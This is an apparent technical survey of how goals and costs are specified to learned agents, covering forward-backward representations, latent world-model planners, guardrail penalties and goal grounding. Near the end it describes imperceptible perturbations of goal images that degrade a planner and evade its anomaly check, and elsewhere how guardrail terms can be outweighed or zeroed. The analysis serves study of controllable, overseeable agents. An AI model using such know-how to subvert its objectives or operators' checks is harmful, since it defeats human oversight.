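Touati and Ollivier's method learns the features as well. It starts from the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the discounted amount of time the agent spends in state s′ if it takes action a in s and then follows its policy. For rewards that depend only on the state, the derivation has four steps.

1. The value of an action is the time spent in each state multiplied by that state's reward, so Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′), summed over all s′.
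2. Two networks, F (forward) and B (backward), learn to approximate M. For a policy π_z, which takes a vector z as input, M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′), where ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′.
3. Substituting this into the first formula gives Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r is the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the training data. This one vector is all that the agent receives of the reward function.
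4. The policy π_z always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. If z = z_r, that quantity is the policy's own value for the reward r. A policy that already takes the action its own value function ranks highest everywhere is optimal.

Training uses no rewards. The program picks vectors z at random and adjusts F and B until their product predicts which states π_z reaches. Afterwards, an operator can write a reward function r, average r(s′)B(s′) over stored states, and give the resulting z to the policy.

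The operator can specify some goals without the averaging. To send the agent to a state g, the operator sets z = B(g). To make it avoid h on the way, the operator subtracts a multiple of B(h). Setting z = B(g₁) + B(g₂) sends the agent to the nearer of two targets. Touati and Ollivier demonstrated these edits in mazes. They also used the subtraction to steer the agent around forbidden positions in the video game *Ms. Pacman* and with a simulated robot arm.

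### What the vector leaves out

If F and B reproduce M exactly, the policy is optimal for every bounded reward function of the state and action. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that this requires the vector z to have at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action. That is 400 for a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, and infinitely many for a robot with continuous movements. Practical systems use a much shorter vector, so their approximation leaves out part of M.

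For example, suppose the environment is a row of four squares, z has only two numbers, and training has produced B = (1, 0) for squares 1 and 2 and B = (0, 1) for squares 3 and 4. If the agent spent equal time in each square, a reward of 1 on either square 1 or square 2 alone gives z = (¼, 0). A reward of 1 on square 1 and −1 on square 2 gives (0, 0), the same vector as no reward at all.

In general, any part of a reward that is uncorrelated with B has no effect on the agent. Touati and Ollivier expected fine local detail to be lost first, and their experiments showed this. With 25 numbers in a four-room gridworld, the agent often stopped right next to its goal. About 100 numbers were enough to navigate in *Ms. Pacman*.

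An operator gets no warning of this loss, because the averaging step returns a valid-looking z for any reward function, whereas a planner cannot accept a formula with an undefined predicate. The operator could check for the loss by using B to work out which reward z encodes and comparing that with the original on stored states. The designer can also train B only on the part of the state that matters, such as position. Then z needs fewer numbers to represent rewards that depend on position well, but it can't represent any others. As with predicates and hand-written features, someone has to decide beforehand what the goals can be about.

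How much the approximation matters depends on the reward. Touati and Ollivier prove that if the average error in F · B is at most ε, the policy's return falls short of the best possible by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. Zheng and colleagues prove that if the vector is too short, the predicted values for some rewards will be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. The results are compatible because the bound grows with the size of the reward, and training can't remove the error that a short vector leaves.

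Training is another source of error because F and the policy depend on each other and must be learned together. Zheng and colleagues trained the method for 100,000 steps in an environment with three states and three actions, and it did not converge to the correct answer. In their simpler variant, F and B describe only the fixed policy that collected the data. This variant did converge, and on standard tests with a simulated four-legged robot its average score was 645, compared with 246 for the original. On tests with a two-legged walker it scored slightly lower, 379 against 400. However, its policies are only one step of improvement away from the policy that collected the data, so they may be far from optimal for some rewards. When the data are fixed in advance, the original method can also make errors about actions the data do not cover, according to *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement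 Learning* (2025).

Even an exact representation cannot handle some objectives. A reward for fetching the key before the ball depends on what happened earlier, so the state would have to include a record of it. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) also shows that an exact representation may be unable to produce a policy that chooses actions at random, which some objectives require.

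### A humanoid that takes rewards, poses and motions

The best-documented large system of this kind is Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained it on about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings of people, using a forward-backward representation. Its single goal input, z, can encode three kinds of request. For a reward function, z is computed by the averaging described above. For a target pose s, z is B(s), and for a recorded motion, z is the average of B over the motion's frames.

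The researchers compared Meta Motivo with specialist agents trained from scratch for each task. On 45 reward functions, such as ones for jumping or moving forward, Meta Motivo earned 61% of the specialists' rewards on average, and a larger version with 288 million weights earned 72%. On 50 target poses, the smaller version succeeded 48% of the time and the larger one 66%, while the specialists reached 98%. Meta Motivo also reproduced 83% of the recorded motions held back from training. Switching to a new reward function took about ten seconds of computation. *BFM-Zero*, another promptable model for humanoids, followed later in 2025.

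The basic method had trouble with a body this complicated, so the researchers added a second term to the policy's training objective. The policy learns to maximize F(s, a, z) · z plus a score for how closely its movements resemble the human recordings. People who compared video clips of the reward tasks found that Meta Motivo and the specialists did what the task intended about equally often. They judged Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialists more human-like in 4%. Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute the difference to underspecified rewards. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify a gait, so Meta Motivo learns one from the recordings.

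The preference for human movement is therefore an objective that the designers deliberately put outside the goal input. It makes short requests work better, but an operator cannot see it in z or in the reward function behind z, and cannot turn it off by editing either one. It may also hurt performance on requests for movements that people rarely made in the recordings. For instance, Meta Motivo has difficulty with movements on the ground, even when the reward function rewards them.

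## How does a planner with a separate cost function choose actions?

A planner with a separate cost function works out its actions while it runs, whereas a goal-conditioned policy has to learn during training how to act on each goal. The planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost, carries out the start of that sequence, observes the result and plans again. Engineers have long used this method, called model-predictive control, to control machines. Newer designs learn the world model from data.

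### LeCun's six modules

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes the best-known design of this kind but does not report a working system. The proposed agent has six modules. Perception turns sensor readings into a vector s that describes the world's current state. The world model predicts the next state from s and an action. The actor proposes actions, the cost module gives each state a single number, and a short-term memory stores states with their costs. The configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

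The cost of a state is a weighted sum of two groups of terms:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

Engineers write the intrinsic cost terms ICᵢ, and training does not change them. For a robot, they might measure excessive force, dangerous heat or a low battery. LeCun also suggests terms that reward curiosity or human company. He argues that the intrinsic terms have to stay fixed because the agent's behaviour could otherwise drift in a bad direction as it learns.

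The terms TCⱼ make up the critic, a network that learns to predict later intrinsic costs so that the planner doesn't have to simulate far into the future. For example, a robot with a half-full battery may have a low intrinsic cost now, but the critic should return a high number if the robot is walking away from its only charger. To train the critic, the agent takes a stored state s_t, looks up the intrinsic cost a time δ later, and adjusts the network to reduce (TC(s_t) − IC(s_{t+δ}))².

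The configurator conveys a task to the cost module by setting the weights uᵢ and vⱼ. An operator could read these weights, so they are the closest thing in the architecture to a goal input, but the operator does not set them directly. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a task into sub-goals, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists the configurator's construction and training among the unsolved parts. It is therefore unclear how a person's request would become a set of weights.

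The agent can act in two modes. In the slower one, the actor searches for a sequence of actions with a low total predicted cost. In the faster one, a policy network maps the state directly to an action, without using the world model or the cost. The agent can train this policy to imitate the actions it chose by planning.

Two years later, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, divided the objective more simply. A task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, and guardrail objectives are fixed terms meant to keep the agent safe. The task objective applies to the final predicted state, while the guardrails apply to every state along the way. (Whether this would make an agent safe is a separate question.)

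### Planning towards a picture

Working systems implement part of this proposal. They have an encoder, a world model, a search procedure and a very simple cost, and the operator gives the goal as a photograph. Many use LeCun's favoured type of world model, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA predicts the encoding of the next image, not the image itself, so it can ignore details that are hard to predict.

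Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, kept an existing image encoder unchanged and trained only a predictor on recorded runs. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) did something similar with a video encoder and about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled arms in two laboratories absent from those recordings. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained a small encoder and predictor together to make LeWM, which has 15 million weights in total.

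The main training signal in all three is the prediction error, the distance between the predicted and actual encodings of the next image. Training uses no rewards or task labels. When the encoder and predictor are trained together, they can reduce this error to zero by giving every image the same encoding. Every plan would then have a cost of zero, and the planner could not choose between them. LeWM's training therefore includes a second term that keeps the encodings spread out.

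At run time, the systems follow the same steps:

1. Encode the current image as z₀ and the goal image as z_g, the goal vector.
2. Sample many sequences of H actions at random.
3. For each sequence, apply the predictor H times, feeding each prediction into the next, to get the final vector ẑ_H.
4. Score the sequence by its distance from the goal. DINO-WM and LeWM use the squared distance, ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², and V-JEPA 2-AC adds up the absolute differences.
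5. Keep the best sequences, sample new ones near them, and repeat from step 3.
6. Carry out the first action or actions, take a new image and start again.

LeWM samples 300 action sequences per round and keeps 30, for 10 to 30 rounds depending on the task. V-JEPA 2-AC samples 800 for 10 rounds, and in one of the laboratories it took 16 seconds to choose each action.

### One round of the cross-entropy method

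Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method, which represents the plans worth trying by a mean and a spread for each part of the action and updates both after every round.

Suppose a robot's gripper has to move to a point on a table. V-JEPA 2-AC describes an image with more than 360,000 numbers, but this example uses only two, which match the gripper's position. The current image is encoded as (0, 0) and the goal image as (1, 1). Each plan is a single move, and the world model predicts that the move (x, y) leads to the encoding (x, y). The search starts by sampling six candidate moves from a distribution with a mean of (0, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 in each direction.

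| Candidate | Move and predicted vector | Cost for goal (1, 1) | Cost for goal (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.4, 0.6) | 0.32 | 6.12 |
| B | (0.2, 1.2) | 0.68 | 2.88 |
| C | (0.8, 0.0) | 1.04 | 3.24 |
| D | (−0.6, 0.4) | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| E | (0.0, −1.0) | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| F | (−1.2, −0.2) | 6.28 | 0.08 |

For the goal (1, 1), candidates A, B and C have the lowest costs. Their average, (0.8, 0.6), becomes the new mean. Its cost is 0.20, lower than that of any of the six candidates. The standard deviation of the three is 0.49 in each direction, so the next round samples from an area about half as wide. After several rounds the samples cluster around one move, and the robot makes it.

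The last column shows the costs if the operator swaps the goal image for one with the encoding (−1, 0). The candidates and predictions stay the same, but D, E and F now have the lowest costs, so the search moves the other way. Because the goal vector enters the cost of every candidate, the planner in this sense follows its goal input by construction, unlike a goal-conditioned policy.

The real arm's path still depends on the learned parts. In one test of V-JEPA 2-AC, the cost was lowest for a move of about 0.05 units, but the correct move was 0.1 units in the same direction, so the planner would have moved the arm only half as far as it should. Replanning can correct such errors. In a simulated maze, DINO-WM reached the goal in 98% of runs when it replanned and in 80% when it carried out a whole plan without new observations.

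The search uses only the order of the costs, so it fails if a bad plan scores better than a good one. Chahe, Cai and Zhou (2026), in *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation*, found this problem in a version of DINO-WM that they trained for robot navigation. The cost varied between candidates, but it was not lowest around the correct route, and the robot drifted. They added a short training phase in which plans that strayed further from a known route had to receive higher costs. With one encoder, this reduced the robot's average heading error from 9.1 to 7.6 degrees. The cost formula did not change, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

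Instead of sampling, a planner can follow the gradient. It computes how a small change in each action would change the cost, then adjusts the actions to lower it. LeCun's proposal relies on this where the cost is smooth enough, but the method can get stuck. When Zhou and colleagues had each method plan once and carry out the whole plan, gradient descent solved 22% of the mazes, compared with 80% for the cross-entropy method. The cross-entropy method does not guarantee the best plan either. In *Fast-JEPA*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) start the search from a plan produced by a trained network and keep that plan among the candidates. The search then can't return a plan with a higher predicted cost than the starting plan, but they note that this does not guarantee more success in the real environment.

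### What the goal image doesn't specify

A goal image shows where the plan should end and leaves out how to get there. Some planners also score the predicted states along the way. *Stuck in Place* (2026) gives the cost as a weighted sum,

J = Σ α_k ‖ẑ_{t+k} − z_g‖²

where α_k is the weight on the k-th predicted state. By default, the last state gets about 51% of the weight, and the state after the action that the robot will actually carry out gets about 3%. A planner with these weights will readily move away from the goal now if it predicts a better position later. With equal weights, it would be less willing to make the detour. The weights are therefore part of the objective, and the operator cannot see them in the photograph. Unlike Meta Motivo's preference for human movement, however, they are a short list of numbers in the settings, which an engineer can read and change.

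The length of the plan also affects which tasks a planner can complete from a single goal image. In the timed tests, V-JEPA 2-AC planned one action at a time. This works for reaching, where each move can bring the arm closer to the goal, but picking up a cup and placing it elsewhere requires some moves that do not make the scene look more like the final photograph. The researchers therefore supplied three images: the cup in the gripper, the cup near its destination, and the cup in place. The planner worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. It succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box. The researchers had done some of the planning themselves by choosing the images and how long the planner would work towards each one.

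### Penalties and hard limits

Suppose the operator also wants the arm to stay away from a vase. The simplest way is to add a guardrail term to the cost:

total cost = task cost + λ × guardrail cost

Suppose the guardrail cost is 1 for each predicted state in which the arm is within 10 centimetres of the vase, and the weight λ is 1. The planner compares two plans. Plan A goes straight past the vase and ends almost at the goal, so its task cost is only 0.1, but two of its states are within 10 centimetres of the vase. Plan B goes around the vase and runs out of steps before it reaches the goal, so its task cost is 2.0, but its guardrail cost is 0. The total is 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 for A and 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 for B, so the planner chooses B.

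Now the operator chooses a goal further away. Plan A's task cost rises to 1.0 and plan B's to 5.0. The totals are 3.0 and 5.0, so the planner chooses plan A and the arm goes past the vase. The guardrail and its weight haven't changed, but the detour now adds 4.0 to the task cost, which is more than the 2.0 penalty for plan A. With this goal, the planner would choose plan B only if λ were above 2. Retraining the encoder can cause the same problem, because it can change the scale of the distances.

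LeCun's guardrails are terms of this kind. He calls them immutable in the 2024 version, but in the 2022 formula the configurator sets the weight uᵢ of every intrinsic term, and a term with a weight of 0 has no effect on the plan even if the term itself never changes. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives, including its guardrails, difficult to control.

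A hard constraint avoids the trade-off. The planner rejects any plan with a predicted state too close to the vase, so it rejects plan A however low its task cost is. The designer then has to decide what the arm should do if no plan remains, for instance stay still. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) includes an example of each approach among its comparison methods. One adds a penalty that is zero near states known to be safe and grows with the square of the distance outside that region. Large violations get a very high penalty, but the planner still weighs it against the other costs. The other method doesn't change the planning cost, but overrides the chosen action afterwards if a learned safety score is too low.

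Both depend on predictions. The planner works with latent vectors, so another network usually has to estimate from a predicted vector whether the arm is too close to the vase. As *JEPA-Shield* (2026) points out, this estimate can be wrong because the predicted vector is wrong or because the network misreads it. A good safety score therefore doesn't prove that the arm will miss the vase. The classical planner's guarantee was limited in the same way, since it held only if the actions worked as described.

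A planner can enforce a limit on actions without predicting their outcomes. V-JEPA 2-AC samples only movements that shift the gripper by at most about 13 centimetres each. The researchers chose this limit because the world model's training data contained few larger movements, not for safety, but it holds even when the world model is wrong. However, few safety requirements can be written as simple limits on actions. "Stay away from the vase" concerns where the arm ends up, and the same small movement may be harmless in one place and break the vase in another.

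### What has to be relearned after an edit

An explicit cost function is easy to replace, but other parts of the agent may have learned from the old one. How much the agent must relearn depends on which parts learned from it.

| Design | Parts that absorb the objective | Relearn after an edit | Can usually keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure planner (DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC, LeWM) | None | Nothing | Encoder and world model |
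| Planner with a critic (LeCun's proposal) | Critic and any policy trained on its plans | Critic and policy | Encoder and world model |
| Dreamer | Reward predictor, critic and actor, and partly the encoder | Reward predictor, critic and actor | Much of the world model |
| MuZero | The whole network | Potentially everything | Some weights, as a starting point |

Editing a pure planner's objective requires no retraining, and the edit can be more than a new goal image. DINO-WM's cost is a straight-line distance between vectors, which does not account for obstacles. A planner with this kind of cost can get stuck behind a wall, close to the goal by this measure, and keep repeating the same useless moves. *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* (2026) adds a term to the cost that pushes the planner away from states it has already visited in the current run, without changing the encoder or the world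 model.

The new goal still has to be one that the world model can plan for. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, DINO-WM succeeded 8% of the time when trained on 200 recorded runs and 92% of the time when trained on 18,500. Maes and colleagues tested LeWM on starts and goals from the same recorded run, typically 25 steps apart. Their results show that a planner can switch between many goals of a familiar kind, but they are weaker evidence about goals unlike anything in the recordings. For those goals, the world model might need more data, even though the cost function does not.

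In LeCun's architecture, the critic has learned to predict the costs that applied before an operator's edit. In the earlier grid with the flower bed, the agent can reach the key in four moves by crossing three flower-bed squares or in eight by going around. Each move costs 1. The planner looks one move ahead and uses the critic to estimate the cost of the remaining moves. The operator then adds a cost of 2 for each flower-bed square. Crossing now costs 4 + 6 = 10 and going around costs 8, so the agent should go around. But the planner counts the added cost only for the first flower-bed square. It adds the cost of that move, 3, to the critic's outdated estimate of 3 for the remaining moves and gets 6. For going around it gets 1 + 7 = 8, so it crosses the flower bed.

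The edited cost function is correct and anyone can read it, but the agent acts on a mixture of the new objective and the old one until the critic is retrained. If the memory holds the right states, the program can recompute their costs and retrain the critic without new experience. A separate critic for each cost term would allow faster edits, as successor features do, but the critics' predictions would still describe how the agent behaved under the old weights.

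The policy that imitates earlier plans has a worse version of the same problem, because it does not use the cost function at all. If the agent acts through this policy, editing the cost function has no effect until the planner produces new plans and the policy learns from them. If the policy only suggests where the search should start, the planner can correct it, but a short search may not get far from the old plan.

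Some existing planners with learned value estimates also use the task's reward to train other components. TD-MPC, which Nicklas Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2022, plans in latent space and learns to predict rewards, and these predictions help shape its encoder. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes the world model itself specific to the task, since an encoder trained partly to predict one reward may discard information that another reward depends on.

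### Dreamer and MuZero

Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses its world model mainly for training. The world model learns to predict observations and rewards. An actor and a critic then train on imagined runs inside it, and the actor learns to maximize predicted reward. At deployment, the actor chooses actions directly, without using search or a reward function, so editing the reward at that point does not change its behavior.

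To change Dreamer's objective, someone has to retrain the reward predictor on the new reward, then retrain the actor and critic. This can happen in imagination, which requires less new experience than starting over in the real environment. But Dreamer's existing experience comes from its attempts to earn the old reward, so an agent that learned to cross the flower bed may have rarely seen the path around it. Zhou and colleagues note that a world model trained this way is accurate only for the situations its policy visited, and they conclude that such systems need retraining for every new task.

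MuZero looks more like LeCun's planner. This program from Google DeepMind learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, and it searches through possible moves with a learned model before it acts. However, the model learns to predict only what the search needs. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) writes the training loss as

l = Σ (l_policy + l_value + l_reward)

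summed over the present and K imagined steps. The three terms measure errors in predicting which move to choose, how much reward will follow in the long run, and how much the next step will bring. No term requires the model's internal state to match the board or the screen.

The original MuZero paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), defends this choice. If engineers train the representation and the model separately from the planning, the agent cannot adapt them to plan better, and the model's errors may add up during the search. The paper favours "value equivalence", meaning that planning in the model gives the same values as planning in the real environment. This is a direct argument against the separation that makes a pure planner easy to edit.

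The drawback is that the model may lack information that a new objective needs. Suppose MuZero trains in the grid with a reward only for reaching the key. The flowers affect neither the rewards nor the best route, so the internal state can leave them out. If the operator later adds a penalty for stepping on them, replacing the reward predictor may not be enough, because the internal state may not show where the flowers are. The operator might have to retrain the whole network.

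The model was also less general than value equivalence might suggest, even for the reward it had trained on. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that it generally could not evaluate different policies correctly, and that its errors were larger for policies that differed more from the one that had collected the training data. It was also a poor basis for planning from scratch. The paper suggests that MuZero may succeed largely because training the model gives it better representations of values and policies, while its learned policy keeps the search close to familiar moves. A new objective will often require unfamiliar moves, for which the model's predictions were least reliable.

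## What does a goal vector in a learned space refer to?

When a planner such as DINO-WM or LeWM encodes a goal photograph, the resulting vector refers to whatever states of the world the encoder places near it. These may not be the states the operator had in mind.

### The cup, the arm and the light

Suppose an operator uses a photograph to tell a robot to put a cup at a certain spot on a table. The photograph shows the cup there, along with the robot's arm parked on the left and morning sun on the table. The operator cares only about the cup's position, but nothing in the image indicates this.

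Suppose also that the encoder turns each image into three numbers: the cup's position and the arm's position, both in decimetres, and the brightness. Plan A puts the cup exactly in place but leaves the arm 3 decimetres from its position in the photograph. Plan B leaves the cup 1 decimetre short but puts the arm on the left, as in the photograph. Ignoring brightness, the squared distance to the goal vector is 9 for plan A and 1 for plan B, so the planner chooses B. If the encoder multiplied the cup's position by 4, plan B's squared distance would be 16 and the planner would choose A, even though the photograph is the same. Brightness adds the same amount to both squared distances, so it doesn't affect the choice unless the robot can reach the light switch.

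One remedy is to specify only the part of the goal that matters. In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026), a small network translates a target position into a goal vector, and planning works about as well as with a full observation of the goal. But the goal vector still has to contain some arm pose, even when the target specifies only a cube's position. In one such task, success fell by up to 10 percentage points when the network was not given the current state and so could not match the arm pose to it.

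A planner can also fail to act on what its goal image shows. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2-AC on 14 tasks with a simulated arm, using a goal image for each task. The arm had to pick up a banana, a cube or a bowl, or put a block into a red or a green bin. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in all 25 trials in which the target was the bowl or the green bin, and in none of the other 45. A planner that always chose the bowl and the green bin, whatever the image showed, would have scored the same. The researchers had adapted the system to choose among 16 ready-made movements, so it might do better with its usual search.

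### Which differences the encoder registers

Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, measured what LeWM's encoder responds to in Push-T, a simulated task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block. They re-rendered thousands of scenes with one thing changed. Moving the block one pixel shifted the latent vector about three times as far as moving the disc one pixel. The encoder therefore weights the block more heavily, much like the factor of 4 in the cup example, although nobody chose this weighting.

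In a different set of scenes, the same kind of encoder captured almost none of the information needed for the task. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with several small objects and coloured zones. A LeWM model solved 98% of Push-T trials, but one trained the same way on the new scenes succeeded in only 3 of 1,200. A goal image might clearly show the red object in the green zone, but the researchers could not recover the positions of the objects or the pusher from the latent vector. Their estimate of the pusher's position was about as bad as always guessing the average position. Every plan received nearly the same score, so the planner had no basis for choosing between them.

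Strohm and colleagues trace the failure to how little of the image responds to the robot's actions. Random actions changed 0.37% of the image per step, compared with 0.64% in Push-T. An encoder that ignores such small changes still gets a low prediction error. Doubling the objects' radius did not help because the pusher still rarely moved them. Making the objects lighter and the pusher larger and faster raised success to 53%. Their own fix was to train the encoder so that a second network could infer the robot's action from two consecutive latent vectors. This raised success to 35% overall and 99% on tasks that only required moving the pusher, but success on the hardest pushing tasks remained at zero.

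Training on varied appearances can do similar damage. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, trained one model on Push-T recordings with a single appearance and another on the same movements rendered in 24 different appearances. Success fell from 72% with the first model to 9% with the second, and a repair like that of Strohm and colleagues raised it to 77%. The current image and the goal image had the same appearance in these tests, so the drop came from a worse encoder rather than a difference in appearance between the two images. Success at moving a cube with a robot arm stayed at about 61%, so the effect depends on the task.

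### An error of 3 centimetres

Even when an encoder represents the right objects, it may not record their positions precisely enough to judge whether a goal has been met. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, tested this on a simulated stacking task. A trial succeeded if the robot's hand came within 2 cm of its position in the goal image and the cube came within 4 cm of its own. When they used linear regression to read the hand's position from LeWM's latent vector, the median error was 3.15 cm. With three pretrained encoders it was between 2.1 and 4.0 cm, so the median error exceeded the 2 cm limit for all four.

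They then trained LeWM with an extra linear layer that had to predict selected positions from the latent vectors, and removed the layer before planning. When the layer predicted only the hand's position, the error fell to 0.14 cm, but the success rate went from 30.1% to 28.8%, which was not a statistically significant change. Success rose only when the layer predicted both hand and cube positions, and then by 5 points. On three other manipulation tasks, the best choice of positions raised success by 3.4 to 3.9 points. Most of these results come from one training run per model, and five stacking models trained on both hand and cube positions gained between 1 and 11 points.

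The hand-only result combines two opposite effects. Success rose by 5.9 points in trials where the cube was already in place and fell by 8.2 points where the robot had to carry it. Training on the cubes alone helped with carrying but lowered success by 7.9 points in trials that required only a hand movement, even though it also made the hand's position easier to read. In a separate system built on the frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, hand supervision cut the error in the predicted hand position from 1.18 to 0.58 cm, but success fell from 29.5% to 24.4%.

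A position can be readable from a vector without having much influence on the cost. Suppose the first number in the vector is ten times the cup's position and the second is a tenth of the hand's position. A regression recovers both perfectly because it can rescale each number. But a 1 cm error in the cup's position adds 100 to the squared distance, while the same error in the hand's position adds 0.01. This may be part of the explanation, but when Hara and Suzuki gave the hand more weight in V-JEPA 2's cost, success did not recover. They leave the cause open. Whatever the cause, finding the right position in a goal vector does not show that the planner will act on that position.

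### Close to the goal, but behind a wall

The planner also uses the distance to the goal vector to measure progress, so a correctly placed goal vector is not enough. In Bhosikar and colleagues' tests, LeWM's distance levelled off quickly. Moving the block by 32 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide gave 88% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes. Far from the goal, the distance is therefore nearly the same for a bad position and a slightly better one.

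Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, compared latent distance with true path length in a simulation where a ball has to pass through a doorway to reach a goal in another room. In 71.9% of the pairs of positions they tested, the position with the shorter legal path to the goal also had the lower latent cost. For positions across the wall from the goal, the figure was 48.5%, no better than chance.

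The paper's solution is a small network, an adapter, that transforms both the predicted and the goal vectors before the planner compares them. The adapter is trained on the planner's own runs, which start near the goal at first and then gradually further away. On a successful run, later positions should generally have a lower cost than earlier ones. The adapter raised agreement with path length to 85.8% on layouts it had not trained on, and to 77.1% across the wall. The success rate rose from 54% to 98% in the two-room task and from 82% to 96% in a U-shaped maze.

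The goal image stays the same, but the adapter becomes part of the objective. If the successful runs had all crossed the flower bed from the earlier examples, the adapter would probably learn to count standing among the flowers as progress. The method also needs a separate signal that marks which runs succeeded, so somebody must already have defined the goal in another form.

Better encoders alone would not solve this problem. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the world model with the real simulator and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and objects from their targets. With five-step plans, success still fell from 92% when the target was five steps ahead to 41% when it was twenty steps ahead.

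### Goals in words

A sentence such as "put the cup by the window" doesn't specify the arm's position or the lighting. To use the sentence as a goal, a latent planner needs a way to compare it with a predicted outcome.

Strohm and colleagues trained a small network to translate a sentence and the current image into a goal vector for their repaired model. Given a sentence, the planner reached the named zone in 84% of navigation trials, compared with 100% when it had a goal image. On the two easier levels of an object-pushing task, a single sentence led to success in about 5% of trials, compared with 24% for a goal image. Dividing the task into three sentences, starting with "Position the pusher behind the red object", raised success to 25%.

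*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents LAGO, a system that generates the intermediate steps automatically. LAGO takes one sentence and predicts the latent vectors of five points along the way, from 20% to 100% complete, then predicts them again after each move. It scores plans by how close they pass to each point. In a grid world with water hazards, LAGO succeeded in 84% of trials with a goal ten steps away, while a policy that imitated demonstrations succeeded in 30%. LAGO failed when it predicted only one vector instead of five. It was also less successful at moving a cube with a robot arm. At the two longest distances, it succeeded in 29% and 11% of trials, while the imitation policy succeeded in 45% and 40%.

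Li and colleagues' Grounded World Model (GWM) avoids the translation by predicting outcomes in the latent space of an existing model that matches videos with descriptions. The planner picks the movement whose predicted outcome best matches the instruction. GWM chose among 12 known movements and succeeded on 87% of 288 simulated tasks with new pictures and instructions. Ten robot policies trained on the same demonstrations averaged 22%. On a real arm, GWM completed 55 of 60 pick or place steps.

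What a sentence refers to in this system depends on the matching model and the camera's position. Li and colleagues tested several matching models by giving the planner the true outcomes instead of predictions. The planner succeeded in 93% of the tasks with the model they chose, and in 33% with a smaller model from the same family. When the camera was on one side of the simulated table, "the yellow object" led the arm to the banana in all five trials. When it was on the other side, where the banana looked small and lay in shadow, the planner chose the wrong object every time. Averaging the scores from both cameras corrected the error.

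### Is a sentence easier to check than an image?

A goal written as a sentence is easier to read, and testers can more easily check whether the agent follows it because they can change only one word. Strohm and colleagues swapped the positions of the named zone and a zone of another colour, so that the wrong zone was where the target would usually be. The pusher ended closer to the named zone in all 300 trials. When they instead named a colour not in the scene, overall success fell from about 25% to 2.5%, which confirms that the planner was using the word.

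But the planner works with vectors, and the sentence does not show what the translation added. *π0.7* (2026), which describes a robot control model, points out that "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. A goal image can show the grasp, but a system given a sentence has to fill it in from its training, and the operator finds out how when the robot moves. The operator can partly check a generated vector by looking up which known images lie closest to it. When Strohm and colleagues did this for the pushing stages, the closest image was the intended one in at least 94% of cases for two of their three translation networks, and in 76% to 100% for the third.

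An image is not a reliable record of the goal either. Bhosikar and colleagues made changes to goal images that people could not see, and LeWM's success on Push-T fell from 87% to 32%. Random noise twice as strong had almost no effect. LeWM can flag observations that differ from its predictions, but it never predicts the goal image, so this check cannot catch the alteration. Altering the live camera images did about as much damage, so replacing the goal image with a sentence would not remove the weakness.

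I would therefore prefer a sentence for goals that concern a few nameable objects, as long as someone tests it with decoys. For an exact grasp or arrangement, an image contains more of what the operator needs to specify, but the operator still has to find out which parts of the image affect the cost.

### Ontological crises and the pointers problem

Peter de Blanc's philosophical paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) raised the underlying problem before any of these systems existed. De Blanc considered an agent whose goal refers to the states of its own model of the world, its ontology. If the agent replaces this model with a better one, the old states may no longer exist, which would leave the goal undefined. He called this an ontological crisis.

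A cleaning robot may have a model with three rooms and the goal of being in the kitchen, then learn a finer model with hundreds of positions and no rooms. De Blanc proposed looking for a probabilistic mapping between the two sets of states that makes the models behave as similarly as possible, then using it to translate the goal. This could work for the kitchen if a group of positions behaves much as the old room did. It doesn't help with distinctions that neither model needs for its predictions, even if somebody set the goal because of them.

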